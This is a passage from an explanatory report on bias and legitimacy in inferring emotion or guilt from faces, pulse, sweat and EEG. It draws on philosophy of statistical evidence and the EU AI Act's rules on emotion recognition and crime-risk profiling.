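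Google researchers have since built a much better system and tested it on far more people (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025, *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life*). It estimated heart rate from eight-second videos that phones took when their owners unlocked them. The average error was 5.0% for the lightest of three skin-tone groups, 5.1% for the middle group and 7.8% for the darkest. The researchers called the system equitable because these differences were within the five-percentage-point margin they had set in advance.

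But those errors cover only the videos that passed the system's quality check. It got a valid reading from 58% of videos in the lightest group, 45% in the middle group and 25% in the darkest. A two-minute interview contains 15 such segments, so at these rates it would give about nine readings for a light-skinned applicant and four for a dark-skinned one. Discarding poor videos is sensible for a daily record of resting heart rate, because the phone will soon take more. But an interviewer who wants to know how someone reacted to one question may have no reading for that moment.

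Errors can also vary more in one group than in another when the average error is similar. In the four studies of wearable devices that Singh pooled, the average error in pulse was close to zero for every skin group, and he found no significant bias. But 95% of the errors fell between about −16 and +14 beats a minute for light skin, and between −34 and +33 for dark skin. If the errors follow a bell curve, a device would overstate the pulse by 20 beats or more about once in 400 readings for light skin and once in 9 for dark skin. A rule that treated a 20-beat rise as a sign of fear would then produce far more false alarms for people with dark skin. Only 16 of the 176 people in these studies had dark skin, so the true difference may be much smaller or larger.

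Other results for wearables are more reassuring. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors*, one of the studies that Singh included, concluded that skin tone did not appear to drive the errors. *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, which tested 25 people, found similar errors at rest, 2.3 beats per minute for light skin and 3.0 for dark, but during hard exercise the errors were 3.5 for light skin and 16.5 for dark. Someone sitting in an interview is much closer to rest than to hard exercise, so a wristband may be about equally accurate across skin tones there.

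Researchers often lack the data to check whether cameras measure heart rate equally well on all skin tones. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi examined 100 studies of heart rate from video and found that people with darker skin were significantly underrepresented (*Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*). *SAMA* (2026) introduces a new method but could not analyse skin tone in any of its five public datasets. Attempts to estimate skin tone from the recordings gave results that depended mostly on lighting and camera settings. *Validity and Reliability of the Heart Rate Matching Task* describes an online experiment that excluded everyone who wasn't white, because video measures heart rate poorly on darker skin. This avoided bad data in that experiment, but if others do the same, developers will have even less data with which to fix the problem.

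### Sweat and hair

Skin conductance depends on sweat, not light, so pigment cannot interfere with it in the same way, but groups may still differ. In *Structural inequities contribute to racial/ethnic differences in neurophysiological tone*, a study of people who had experienced trauma, Black participants had a lower resting level on average than white participants. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen white participant would have a higher level than a randomly chosen Black participant about 69% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how strongly they responded to a threat. The researchers link the resting difference partly to unequal living conditions, so the sensor may be recording a real difference between bodies. Even then, a program that took a high resting level as a sign of anxiety would treat the groups differently.

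Some people produce hardly any skin conductance signal. *Adverse Childhood Experiences Underlie Race‐Related Differences in Neural Reactivity to Stress* excluded the skin conductance data of 63 of its 301 participants because the signal was too weak. These people did not differ significantly from the others in family income or exposure to violence. In a lie detection test, an examiner might mistake a weak signal for calm.

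Electroencephalography (EEG), the method behind the "brain mapping" that the accused man in Gujarat wanted, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The electrodes usually sit in a cap, with gel or salt water to carry the current. Thick, coily or braided hair can hold the electrodes away from the skin. *Systemic Racism in EEG Research* adds that African hair absorbs less liquid, which may leave too much solution around the electrode. *Hair me out* warns that the resulting poor signal can affect clinical diagnoses. Researchers sometimes ask Black volunteers to undo their braids, and many would understandably rather not take part.

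### Same smile, different score

Software can also give a biased score to a perfectly recorded face. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue ran the official photographs of 400 professional basketball players through two commercial emotion recognition programs, Face++ and Microsoft's. The players were all men of similar age and fitness, photographed for the same purpose. Face++ rated black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's program rated black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the gap disappeared as their smiles widened.

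Nobody asked the players how they felt, so Rhue could not show which scores were wrong. A smile score also doesn't measure the brows, and the two groups may have held their brows differently. But it seems unlikely that black players were really angrier at having their picture taken. An employer who used either program would have judged them less friendly.

Later audits have found other gaps in accuracy. *Age Bias in Emotion Detection* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) tested four commercial programs on photographs of young, middle-aged and older people. All four were most accurate for the young and least accurate for the old. Wrinkles may be part of the reason, since a permanent fold between the brows can look like a frown. The programs showed little or no difference in accuracy between men and women.

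For *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024) generated sets of nearly identical scenes in which only the person's apparent race or gender changed. They found significant differences in the models' answers. Because the pictures were artificial, the researchers could control everything else in the image, which Rhue could not. The study doesn't show how often such differences would occur with real photographs, and its results may not apply to newer models.

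The people who label training images may be one source of these differences. In *Facing Prejudice* (2003), Hugenberg and Bodenhausen showed white Americans short films of computer-generated faces that changed gradually from hostile to friendly. Participants with more implicit prejudice saw the hostility last longer on black faces, although the expressions were the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (Chen and Joo, 2021) also found bias in the data that developers use, where labels for happiness and anger depended on gender even among faces with the same measured muscle movements.

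Suppose annotators label many faces with lowered brows, and call 40% of the black men "angry" but only 25% of the white men. A program trained on those labels can measure the brows to a fraction of a millimetre and still learn to score the two groups differently, since other parts of the picture reveal race.

### People whose faces move differently

A disability can keep feelings from showing in a person's movements, as when Parkinson's disease stiffens the face. In *Culture, Gender and Health Care Stigma* (2011), Tickle-Degnen and colleagues asked health practitioners in the United States and Taiwan to judge Parkinson's patients from video clips. In both countries, the practitioners considered patients with stiffer faces more depressed, less sociable and less mentally capable. A program that learned from their ratings would repeat the mistake.

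In *Communicating Without the Face* (2014), Bogart and colleagues found that observers formed less favourable impressions of people with severe facial paralysis, but the impressions improved when those people expressed more with their voices and bodies. A program that analyses only the face would miss these vocal and bodily cues.

Autistic people's expressions can also differ from what others expect. In *Can Neurotypical Individuals Read Autistic Facial Expressions?*, Brewer and colleagues (2016) found that observers recognised emotions posed by autistic people less well than those posed by non-autistic people. Autistic observers had the same difficulty, so hiring autistic annotators would not by itself solve the problem.

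Gaze also depends on upbringing. In *Cultural Display Rules Drive Eye Gaze During Thinking* (2006), McCarthy and colleagues questioned Canadian, Trinidadian and Japanese participants. When they knew the answers, the Trinidadians kept the most eye contact and the Japanese the least. When they had to think, the Canadians and Trinidadians looked up and the Japanese looked down. An interviewer who interpreted a downward glance as shame would often misjudge a Japanese applicant who was thinking about the answer.

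### Equal guilt, unequal accusations

An invented case shows how a difference in gaze affects a rule that applies to everyone. Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, 100 of whom are guilty. A camera records perfectly who looks away when questioned, and the police flag everyone who does. Among the guilty, 80% look away in both groups. Among the innocent, 60% look away in A, where people consider it rude to stare at an official, and 20% in B.

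| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty people flagged | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Innocent people flagged | 540 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| False positive rate | 540/900 = 60% | 180/900 = 20% |
| Chance that a flagged person is guilty | 80/620 ≈ 13% | 80/260 ≈ 31% |

An innocent member of A is three times as likely to come under suspicion as an innocent member of B. A model trained on both groups without data on group membership would give every flagged person an 18% chance of guilt (160 out of 880), which is too high for A and too low for B. These disparities arise even though the camera made no errors, the same rule applied to everyone, and guilt was equally common in both groups.

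### What technical remedies can fix

Better sensors can fix faults in recording. A laser emits a much narrower band of light than an ordinary oximeter's lamp, so skin pigment has less effect on the mix of wavelengths. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (Pologe, You and colleagues, 2025) reports success in a pilot with 18 people. That is too few to settle the matter, and the team included researchers from a company that develops such monitors. Radio waves can detect a pulse without relying on reflected light. *CardiacMamba* (2025) combines them with video and reports a gap of only 0.26 beats a minute between the average errors for light and dark skin.

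EEG has cheaper solutions. Broor, Ogunniyi and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Test Novel EEG Electrode Attachments for Type 4 Afro-textured Hairstyles*, made 3D-printed attachments that anchor electrodes in the hair itself, and tested them on 17 adults. *Implementation of mobile EEG for resting-state and visual evoked potentials* reports a study in rural Ethiopia in which researchers used dry electrodes and asked mothers to braid their children's hair low. The main result of *Inclusive mobile brain-body imaging achieves equivalent EEG data quality across racial groups*, stated in its title, suggests that much of the old gap came from equipment and procedure. These improvements would not have helped group A, because the camera already recorded their gaze perfectly.

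More varied training data helps when a program has learned too little about some people. In the study by Nowara and colleagues, a neural network trained almost entirely on lighter skin beat the simpler methods on most skin types but did worst of all on the darkest. *A Skin-Tone-Aware Dual-Representation Remote Photoplethysmography Framework for Contactless Respiratory Rate Estimation* (2026) reports that training on combined datasets reduced the error in breathing rate for the darkest skin. But more data cannot fully make up for a weak signal. Liao and colleagues deliberately recruited many people with very dark skin, and their system still got fewer than half as many valid readings from them as from the lightest group. More data also cannot correct biased labels, because a program trained on more faces labelled by the same annotators learns their stereotypes more thoroughly.

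A personal baseline compares each person with themselves. An interviewer could first ask harmless questions, record how often someone looks away, and then check for a change. This could clear many innocent members of group A, who look away whatever they are asked. It would also allow for a low resting level of skin conductance or the slow blinking of Parkinson's disease. But, as with the polygraph, it doesn't help if the accusation itself frightens innocent people in one group more than in the other.

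Separate calibration uses a different rule for each group. The review of oximeter accuracy describes a study in which a target reading of 92% reliably indicated enough oxygen in white patients, while Black patients needed a target of 95%. Doctors could work this out because they had blood tests to compare with the readings. The adjustment is rough, since two Black patients may have very different skin tones, and it requires someone to record each patient's race.

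For the gaze test, separate calibration would correct the estimated chance of guilt for a flagged person to 13% in A and 31% in B, but it would not equalize the false positive rates. The police could equalize them by randomly ignoring two out of three flags in A, which would leave 180 innocent people under suspicion in each group. But they would then catch only about 27 of the 100 guilty people in A, compared with 80 in B, because looking away is weaker evidence of guilt in A however the results are adjusted.

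The example also assumed that guilty people look away more often than innocent ones, but research on lying gives little reason to believe this. If guilty people look away as often as innocent people in their own group, the police will flag 60 guilty and 540 innocent people in A, and 20 guilty and 180 innocent people in B. A flagged person in either group then has a 10% chance of being guilty, the same as anyone else. A better camera, more data or separate calibration for each group would not change that. Picking people at random would tell the police just as much, and they would suspect about as many people in B as in A.

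## When is an inference from measurements legitimate?

Courts convict drivers every day largely because of breathalyser readings, yet hardly anyone compares them to physiognomy. One difference is how far the conclusion goes beyond the measurement.

### Alcohol, eyelids and knees

When someone drinks, alcohol enters the blood, and some of it passes into the air deep in the lungs. Breath-testing machines in police stations shine infrared light through a driver's breath. Alcohol absorbs particular wavelengths, so the more light the breath absorbs at those wavelengths, the more alcohol it contains.

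England's drink-drive limit is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, or 80 milligrams per 100 millilitres of blood. The two limits are equivalent only if blood holds about 2,300 times as much alcohol as the same volume of breath (80,000 ÷ 35 ≈ 2,286). The true ratio varies from person to person and changes as the body absorbs a drink, so a breath reading can overstate or understate the blood level. Scientists have measured the size of this error. A recent mouthful of whisky can also raise the reading, which is one reason to wait and test again. A blood sample taken at about the same time can show whether the machine was right.

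The police also infer little from the test. It measures alcohol in the driver's body, and the law forbids driving above a certain level, however well he drives. If the police used the same reading as evidence that he meant to run somebody over, the reading would be just as accurate, but the conclusion would be unfounded.

Cameras that detect drowsy drivers have a vaguer target. They often measure the share of the last minute or so during which the eyes were at least 80% closed. Researchers have tested this measure by keeping volunteers awake through the night and counting how often they were slow to respond to a signal. Eye closure is linked to drowsiness because sleepy people's eyelids droop. And a driver whose eyes are shut can't see the road, even if he is wide awake. But sunglasses can keep the camera from measuring the eyes, and it can misclassify naturally narrow eyes as closing.

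Clinical gait analysis hardly goes beyond the measurement. A technician sticks reflective markers on the legs of, say, a child with cerebral palsy, and cameras track them as she walks. Software calculates how far each joint bends at each point in her stride. A surgeon can use the result to help decide whether to lengthen a tight muscle. Slightly misplaced markers can change an angle by several degrees, but the clinic can repeat the test, and the surgeon can examine the child's legs. The surgeon can't tell from the angles alone whether the operation will help her.

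| | Target | Why the signal should follow it | Error | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breath test | Alcohol in the body | Alcohol passes from blood to breath | Measured and published | Blood test |
| Drowsiness camera | Sleepiness | Sleepy people's eyelids droop | Measured, but varies with glasses and lighting | Reaction times |
| Gait analysis | Movement of the joints | The cameras record the movement itself | Usually a few degrees | Repeat test, physical examination |
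| Guilt score from a face | Having committed a crime | No established reason | Unknown | Other evidence of the crime |

Jacobs and Wallach break construct validity down into several kinds of evidence, some of which *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises. A measurement should capture all the relevant aspects of its target, agree with other measurements of it, predict related observable things, and fit what people already know about the target. Breath readings agree with blood tests, predict clumsiness, and rise and fall as expected after a drink. A guilt score might agree closely with another guilt score, but if both programs learned from the same courts' verdicts, they would also share the courts' mistakes. Guilt usually requires both an act and a state of mind at the time, so a score based on a clip of the man's face from a different day could not capture every aspect of it.

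### The best case for measurement

Anyone who rejects a measurement usually has to rely on a person's judgment instead. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue that human judgment makes discrimination very hard to prove, because an employer who rejects a woman may lie about his reasons or not know them.

A program is easier to examine. An investigator can change one detail of the woman's application, run the program again and see whether the score changes. Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish the screener, which scores applicants, from the trainer, which builds the screener out of past data. Records of the training show which outcome the developers chose to predict and what data they used. If few women get through, investigators can work out whether the cause is the choice of outcome, the data, the screening rule or disadvantages that arose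 before anyone applied.

A program can sometimes even correct human bias, but it may need to use race to do so. Suppose teachers write weaker references for students of one race. Only a program that has access to applicants' race can learn that these students get better grades at college than their references suggest, and adjust for it. The user who kept race out of the request about the interview clip may therefore have removed a means of correcting bias.

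The possible benefits are large. Kleinberg and colleagues cite research on New York judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. An algorithm that detained the riskiest defendants first could in principle have let the courts jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of those in jail, would have gained the most.

This is a strong argument for rules that people can inspect, but it shows only that a measured rule can be audited, not that it will pass the audit. The healthcare program that used cost to measure need failed its audit. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves call it naive, "even dangerous", to equate "algorithmic" with "objective". Their argument also depends on developers storing the training data and everything else an investigator would need. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder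 to detect than it is now.

Consistency is also not enough to make an inference legitimate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, use Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two ways a decision can be arbitrary. The decision maker may apply the rule differently from one person to the next, or there may be no good reason for the rule. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their sneakers is arbitrary in the second way, because he applies his rule consistently but has no good reason for it.

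Choosing runners by the color of their sneakers might work for a time. Suppose runners with bigger feet are faster, and the only shop in town sells small sneakers in red and large ones in blue. A coach who chose runners in blue would get a fast team until a second shop opened and sold both colors in all sizes. A guilt score that did well on one police force's recordings could fail in the same way when another force used it.

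Barocas and colleagues also reject the common reply that human minds are black boxes too. Organisations rarely leave important decisions to one person's private judgement. They require reasons and allow appeals because people are biased and inconsistent. If a court used a guilt score, we should compare the score with a trial, in which the accused can question witnesses and call his own, rather than with a detective's hunch.

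### Evidence about this man's act

Suppose, contrary to everything known so far, that 95% of the people flagged by a guilt score are guilty. Some philosophers would still object to convicting anyone on the score alone. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, illustrates the objection with an invented murder. Acting independently, Tice fires 95 pellets at Summers and Simonson fires 5, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that it came from Tice's gun is 95%, yet most people would hesitate to convict Tice of murder rather than attempted murder.

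Applied to the guilt score, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A court should not punish someone if it would be mere luck that its verdict was true.
2. It is mere luck if the evidence has no suitable causal connection with the crime.
3. The guilt score has no such connection with what this man did.

Therefore the court should not punish him on the strength of the score, even if it is usually right.

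Thomson illustrates a suitable connection with the case of a taxi that forces a driver off the road at night in a town where six of the ten taxis belong to Red Cab. If a witness says that the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. But Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection with the accident. Thomson accepts figures that do have one. If the racial makeup of a company's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the figures and the company's refusal to hire a particular applicant, so the figures count as evidence about his case.

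Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, offer a test that is easier to apply, which is whether a belief is sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. They imagine a stadium with 1,000 spectators, only ten of whom bought tickets. Any one spectator is 99% likely to have sneaked in, but a court that convicted a spectator named John on that figure would also have convicted him if he had paid. DNA from a crime scene generally passes the test, because the police would probably not have found the suspect's DNA there if he had not committed the crime. A breath reading also passes, and the concealed information test is meant to.

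A score based on the shape of a man's face lacks the causal connection to guilt that Thomson wants, because he would have the same face if he were innocent. A score based on his blink rate would have that connection if committing the crime made him blink more when questioned. But if he always blinks a lot, or blinks because someone has accused him, he would get the same score whether or not he was guilty. High accuracy across a thousand suspects would not show which of these explanations was true of him.

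The main objection is that courts should care about getting verdicts right, and insisting on sensitive evidence can produce more wrong verdicts. Enoch and colleagues raise this objection to their own account by asking readers to choose a legal system for their children. System A convicts only on sensitive evidence, while System B sometimes convicts without it but convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing A would be "epistemological fetishism". *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, returns to this charge at length. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) likewise argues that reasons unrelated to accuracy do not straightforwardly show that statistics are insufficient for legal responsibility.

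Courts sometimes accept purely statistical evidence. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* (2025) points out that they do so in toxic torts, lawsuits over harm from dangerous substances. Philosophers disagree about what makes such evidence suspect elsewhere, and the philosopher Lewis Ross lists six proposed explanations. Michael Pardo, for example, thinks the law should care about safety, which is roughly the property that a belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), Enoch and Spectre defend their own account against his.

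Enoch and colleagues do have a practical reason for distrusting statistical evidence, which they adapt from work by the law professor Chris Sanchirico. The threat of punishment deters a person only if breaking the law makes punishment more likely. The strength of the deterrent therefore depends on

P(punished | he commits the crime) − P(punished | he does not)

In the stadium case, John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of punishment gives him almost no reason to buy one. Enoch and colleagues admit that real incentives are more complicated, since he could keep his ticket as proof, or a camera might film him climbing the fence. But the argument works well against a guilt score based on facial shape. Obeying the law would do little to protect a man whose face raised his score, and a man whose face lowered it would have less to fear from committing a crime. Both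 might then commit more crimes, and the score could become less accurate because courts relied on it.

### Treating people as individuals

Another objection is that a score judges a person by their resemblance to other people. In an example from Munch and Knudsen's *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, Parker, a college's head of admissions, glances at Muhammad's application and discards it because the name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. The argument is that people have a claim to be treated as individuals, so Parker wrongs Muhammad by treating him merely as a member of a group, even if the crime figures are correct.

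This depends on what it means to treat someone as an individual. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, whom Munch and Knudsen quote, says it means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. Parker fails because he ignored Muhammad's CV, which he had in front of him. A detective who relied on a guilt score and ignored the suspect's alibi would fail too, but one who weighed the score along with the other available evidence would not.

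Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, thinks this leaves out something important. He mentions a woman who wished her doctor would treat her "as an individual and not as my weight". She felt reduced to a single fact about herself, and wasn't only complaining that the doctor had too little information. In Eidelson's view, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they can make choices and partly shape their own lives. Respecting them means giving reasonable weight to the choices they have made and remembering that they can still choose differently. Treating a passenger's future crime as settled because a detector found hostile intent would ignore his ability to change his mind.

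Munch and Knudsen reply that respecting someone's autonomy and treating him as an individual are different things. Wrongfully locking a man up violates his autonomy, but his jailers may know him very well.

A more serious difficulty is that any prediction about a person relies on comparing him with others. Barocas and colleagues discuss an insurer that charges a skilled driver more because he has a red sports car, a type that is often in accidents. He can ask the insurer to put a recording device in his car and judge him by his own driving. But the insurer can estimate his risk from the recordings only by comparing them with those of other drivers. Following the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, they conclude that his real complaint is that the insurer left out relevant facts. Collecting more facts also has a drawback, since many people would rather pay extra than have a device in the car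 record their every journey.

Eidelson accepts that respect for individuals doesn't rule out statistical inferences, even from traits such as race. The objection is therefore to relying on a score alone, as Parker relied on a name. It would still allow a court to hear about an accurate score along with the rest of the evidence.

### Features that a person cannot change

Barocas and colleagues also consider whether the features behind an accurate prediction can make it wrong to use. One argument is that people should be able to affect important decisions about their lives through what they do. A rule based on fixed features, such as country of birth, doesn't let them, so the decision maker ought to prefer an equally accurate rule based on things people can change. A related argument is that people shouldn't be penalized for things they aren't to blame for. Many American states limit how far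 car insurers may count events such as the death of a spouse or child against a customer, even though these can lead to money trouble and so to more claims.

The main objection is that people can also game features they find easy to change, by changing the feature without changing what it is supposed to predict. Teachers do this when they drill pupils for a particular test and raise their scores without teaching them much. If the police used blink rate as evidence of guilt, a guilty man could practise blinking less, and he would have more reason to do so than an innocent man who never expected to be a suspect. A fixed feature such as the shape of the jaw would be much harder to fake.

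The best feature for holding someone responsible is one that changes when his conduct does, not just one he can change. A driver can reliably lower his breath reading by drinking less or waiting longer, which is what the law is meant to encourage. In medicine the objection often doesn't apply. A surgeon measures the gait of a child with cerebral palsy to help her, not to blame her, so it doesn't matter that she cannot choose to walk differently.

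People also need a way to contest a result, and software can make this difficult even when its rule is sensible. Barocas and colleagues describe an American system that assessed whether sick people qualified for a carer. An assessor recorded that one patient had no foot problems, because the patient was an amputee. A person reviewing the case would have seen at once that this was absurd, but the form had no place to explain it.

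### Who has to justify the inference?

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2018) propose making organisations justify certain inferences before using them. They are concerned with what companies can infer from people's data. For example, Facebook may be able to infer users' sexual orientation, race or risk of suicide, and other firms have used Facebook data to decide who can get a loan.

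Under the proposed right, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose, and whether the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. The person concerned could also challenge an unreasonable inference afterwards. A company that sold guilt scores based on blinking would have to justify using blinking as evidence before it scored anyone, rather than leaving suspects to prove their scores wrong.

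An obvious weakness of the proposal is that the company writes the justification and knows much more about the product than the suspect does. To check the justification, outsiders would need access to the data and the program, which Kleinberg and colleagues also ask for.

An organisation could meet the demand for accuracy and still have no right to draw the inference. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that legitimacy comes before fairness, because legitimacy concerns whether a system should have power over people at all, while fairness concerns how the system uses that power. Barocas and colleagues similarly say that reducing racial gaps in the accuracy of facial analysis does not address the fear that governments will use it for oppression. They add that companies often prefer to talk about fairness because it is relatively easy to equalise results between groups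 without examining the system's purpose.

They don't give a minimum accuracy that would make a system legitimate. Typical models in use, including some that help child protection agencies decide which families to investigate, score between 0.7 and 0.8 on an index where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This may be better than what the agency had before, but that does little for parents who wrongly lose a child. Much depends on how much harm an error does and who suffers it. When a bank's fraud detector misses a stolen credit card, American law generally limits the customer's loss to $50, so the bank bears most of the cost and few people worry about the detector's legitimacy.

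### Five conditions and two cases

Together these works suggest five conditions for a legitimate inference from measurements:

1. The target is clear enough for someone to show that a conclusion is wrong, and it suits the purpose of the decision.
2. There is good reason to expect the signal to follow the target, and tests in realistic conditions show how often the result is wrong in each group of people.
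3. If the result is evidence that someone did something, it would probably have been different had he not done it.
4. Whoever decides also considers other relevant evidence, and the person can find out the basis of the result, answer it and have mistakes corrected.
5. The purpose justifies drawing the inference at all, given the harm that errors would do and what would happen without it.

How strictly these conditions should apply depends on the stakes. A drowsiness camera that only sounds a chime meets them fairly easily. Its target is clear enough to test, its signal has a known cause, and the driver has the best evidence about whether he is sleepy and can ignore a false alarm. The maker should still check that the camera works for people with narrow eyes, because a driver who hears a false alarm every few minutes will learn to ignore the chime even when he is falling asleep.

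The case changes if a haulage company uses the same camera to decide which drivers to dismiss. The company is now inferring something like unreliability, but a driver may be tired because it gave him two night shifts in a row. He needs a chance to say so, and the company needs to check its own rota before it blames him. Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties often reveal little about what happens to people, and that critics should examine the organisation that uses it. The camera's error rate would not show whether drivers got more rest or just learned to hide their tiredness.

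The strongest point in favor of the guilt score for the man in the interview clip is its purpose, since the police have good reason to want to know who committed a crime. Its target is also clear enough if the user names the crime. But nobody has shown that blinking, gaze and jaw tension indicate guilt, or measured how often a score based on them would be wrong. The man might well have looked the same if he were innocent. He would also find the score hard to challenge, because he can hardly prove why his jaw was tense. By contrast, if he says in the clip that he was in Leeds on the night of the crime, a detective can check his phone records, and the man can produce his train ticket.

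## What do the law and AI companies' rules forbid?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, came into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and allows others, which it calls high-risk, only if developers and users meet certain requirements. Its rules on inferences from faces, voices and bodies depend on what someone is trying to infer and why, so a developer cannot avoid them by pointing out that the inputs are measurements.

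### What counts as emotion recognition

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines an emotion recognition system as one "for the purpose of identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. Biometric data means personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. A camera system used to infer hostile intent from travellers' movements is therefore an emotion recognition system, even if its maker doesn't intend it to detect emotions.

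The Act's recitals explain its articles but are not binding by themselves. They narrow the definition of emotion recognition. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, emotions include shame, contempt and amusement but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. Detecting an obvious expression or gesture doesn't count as emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer an emotion.

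The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, which is not emotion recognition. It would become emotion recognition if the broadcaster used the same count to decide which newsreaders were unhappy, because the system would then be inferring an emotion. The Commission also warns developers against avoiding the rules by renaming the emotion they infer, such as calling anger an "angry attitude".

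A program that finds anger in the wording of an email uses no biometric data, so it falls outside the definition of an emotion recognition system. One that finds anger in how hard or fast the writer types probably falls within it, since the Commission treats keystroke patterns as biometric data in another example. A chatbot companion that only reads its user's messages is not an emotion recognition system either, but it could become one if it analysed the user's voice.

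The Commission published these draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not strictly binding but will influence regulators, according to *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on the banned practices aren't binding either, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, according to *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (European Commission, 2025).

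### Emotions at work and traits in faces

The EU AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording). The European Commission applies the ban to job applicants as well as employees. A company therefore may not use software to judge from an applicant's face whether she is enthusiastic, even if the software is accurate.

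*Recital 44*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, in particular their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. These shortcomings concern three of the four conditions that Barrett and colleagues used to judge the evidence on faces. The recital also gives reasons that better science would not remove, such as the technology's intrusiveness and the power that employers and schools have over people.

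The workplace ban mentions emotions but not intentions, although the definition of emotion recognition covers both. An employer might therefore argue that the ban doesn't cover lie detectors, because dishonesty is not an emotion. The argument is weak if the device detects fear and treats it as a sign of lying, because it is then inferring an emotion. It is stronger for a test like EyeDetect, which looks for mental effort. Until a court decides, an employer who buys such a test is taking a legal risk.

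A separate ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, trade union membership, religion, philosophical beliefs, sexual orientation or sex life. Research is exempt, so Kosinski could repeat his experiment with neutral faces in Paris without breaching this ban, but a political party could not use his program to sort voters. The ban has no exception for accurate systems, and an accurate one would expose more people's private views.

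The list omits some traits, including ethnic origin and health. Inferring these from biometric data is high-risk but not necessarily banned, so a clinic may use a patient's walk to look for early signs of disease. The Commission's draft puts software that estimates age or sex outside the high-risk category, because European data protection law does not class either as sensitive. The ban also offers little protection against proxies. It applies to systems designed to sort people by race, but not to a hiring program that favours features more common among white applicants without classifying anyone by race. Rejected applicants would have to rely on discrimination law instead.

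### Facts about a crime

The ban closest to the request about the interview clip forbids using AI to assess or predict, based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics, the risk that a person will commit a crime.

Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* illustrdoes this with a German credit score that the Court of Justice considered in 2023. The score placed a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicted that he would repay a loan as they had. A program that compares a man's face with the faces of convicts works similarly. The ban therefore clearly covers software marketed as able to spot future terrorists from their faces alone, such as Faception's.

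The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". The man's blink rate is objective, and anyone can verify it by watching the clip again, but it doesn't qualify because it has no direct link to the crime. His fingerprints on the safe would have such a link, and so would phone records that put him at the scene.

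The word "already" means that the police need those facts before they turn to the software. They cannot suspect the man because of a high score and then cite that suspicion to justify using the score. The facts must also support a person's assessment, so the software cannot replace the detective.

The word "solely" weakens the ban. A developer could add one item unrelated to profiling, such as the number of burglaries in the district, and argue that the ban no longer applies. A court might reject such an obvious workaround, but it would have to decide how much the extra information must contribute to the assessment. Tools that assess the risk of offending without relying solely on profiling are classed as high-risk rather than banned.

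It is also unclear whether the ban covers the user's question. The ban refers to the risk that a person will commit a crime, but the user is asking whether the man has already committed one. A guilt score for a past crime might therefore fall outside the ban and count as high-risk instead, as an emotion recognition system or a tool "similar" to a polygraph. If the user is just curious about a case in the news, most of the Act doesn't apply to him, because its definition of a deployer (a person or organisation that uses an AI system) excludes personal, non-professional use. The Act would apply to a police force that asked the same question.

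### Lawful but high-risk

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* lists as high-risk all emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban. It also lists software that evaluates job candidates, monitors workers or assesses the reliability of evidence in criminal cases, as well as polygraphs and similar tools for police and border officials. The haulage company's use of a drowsiness camera to decide which drivers to dismiss would be high-risk because it monitors workers, although detecting fatigue is not emotion recognition.

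The European Commission gives examples of high-risk systems used at borders. One analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during an interview and gives the officer a "credibility indicator". Another analyses a visa applicant's voice for signs of lying. Software that only transcribes the traveller's interview is not a lie detector and falls outside that category.

| Use | Status under the AI Act |
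|---|---|
| Employer infers employees' anger from their voices | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Call centre infers customers' anger from their voices | High-risk |
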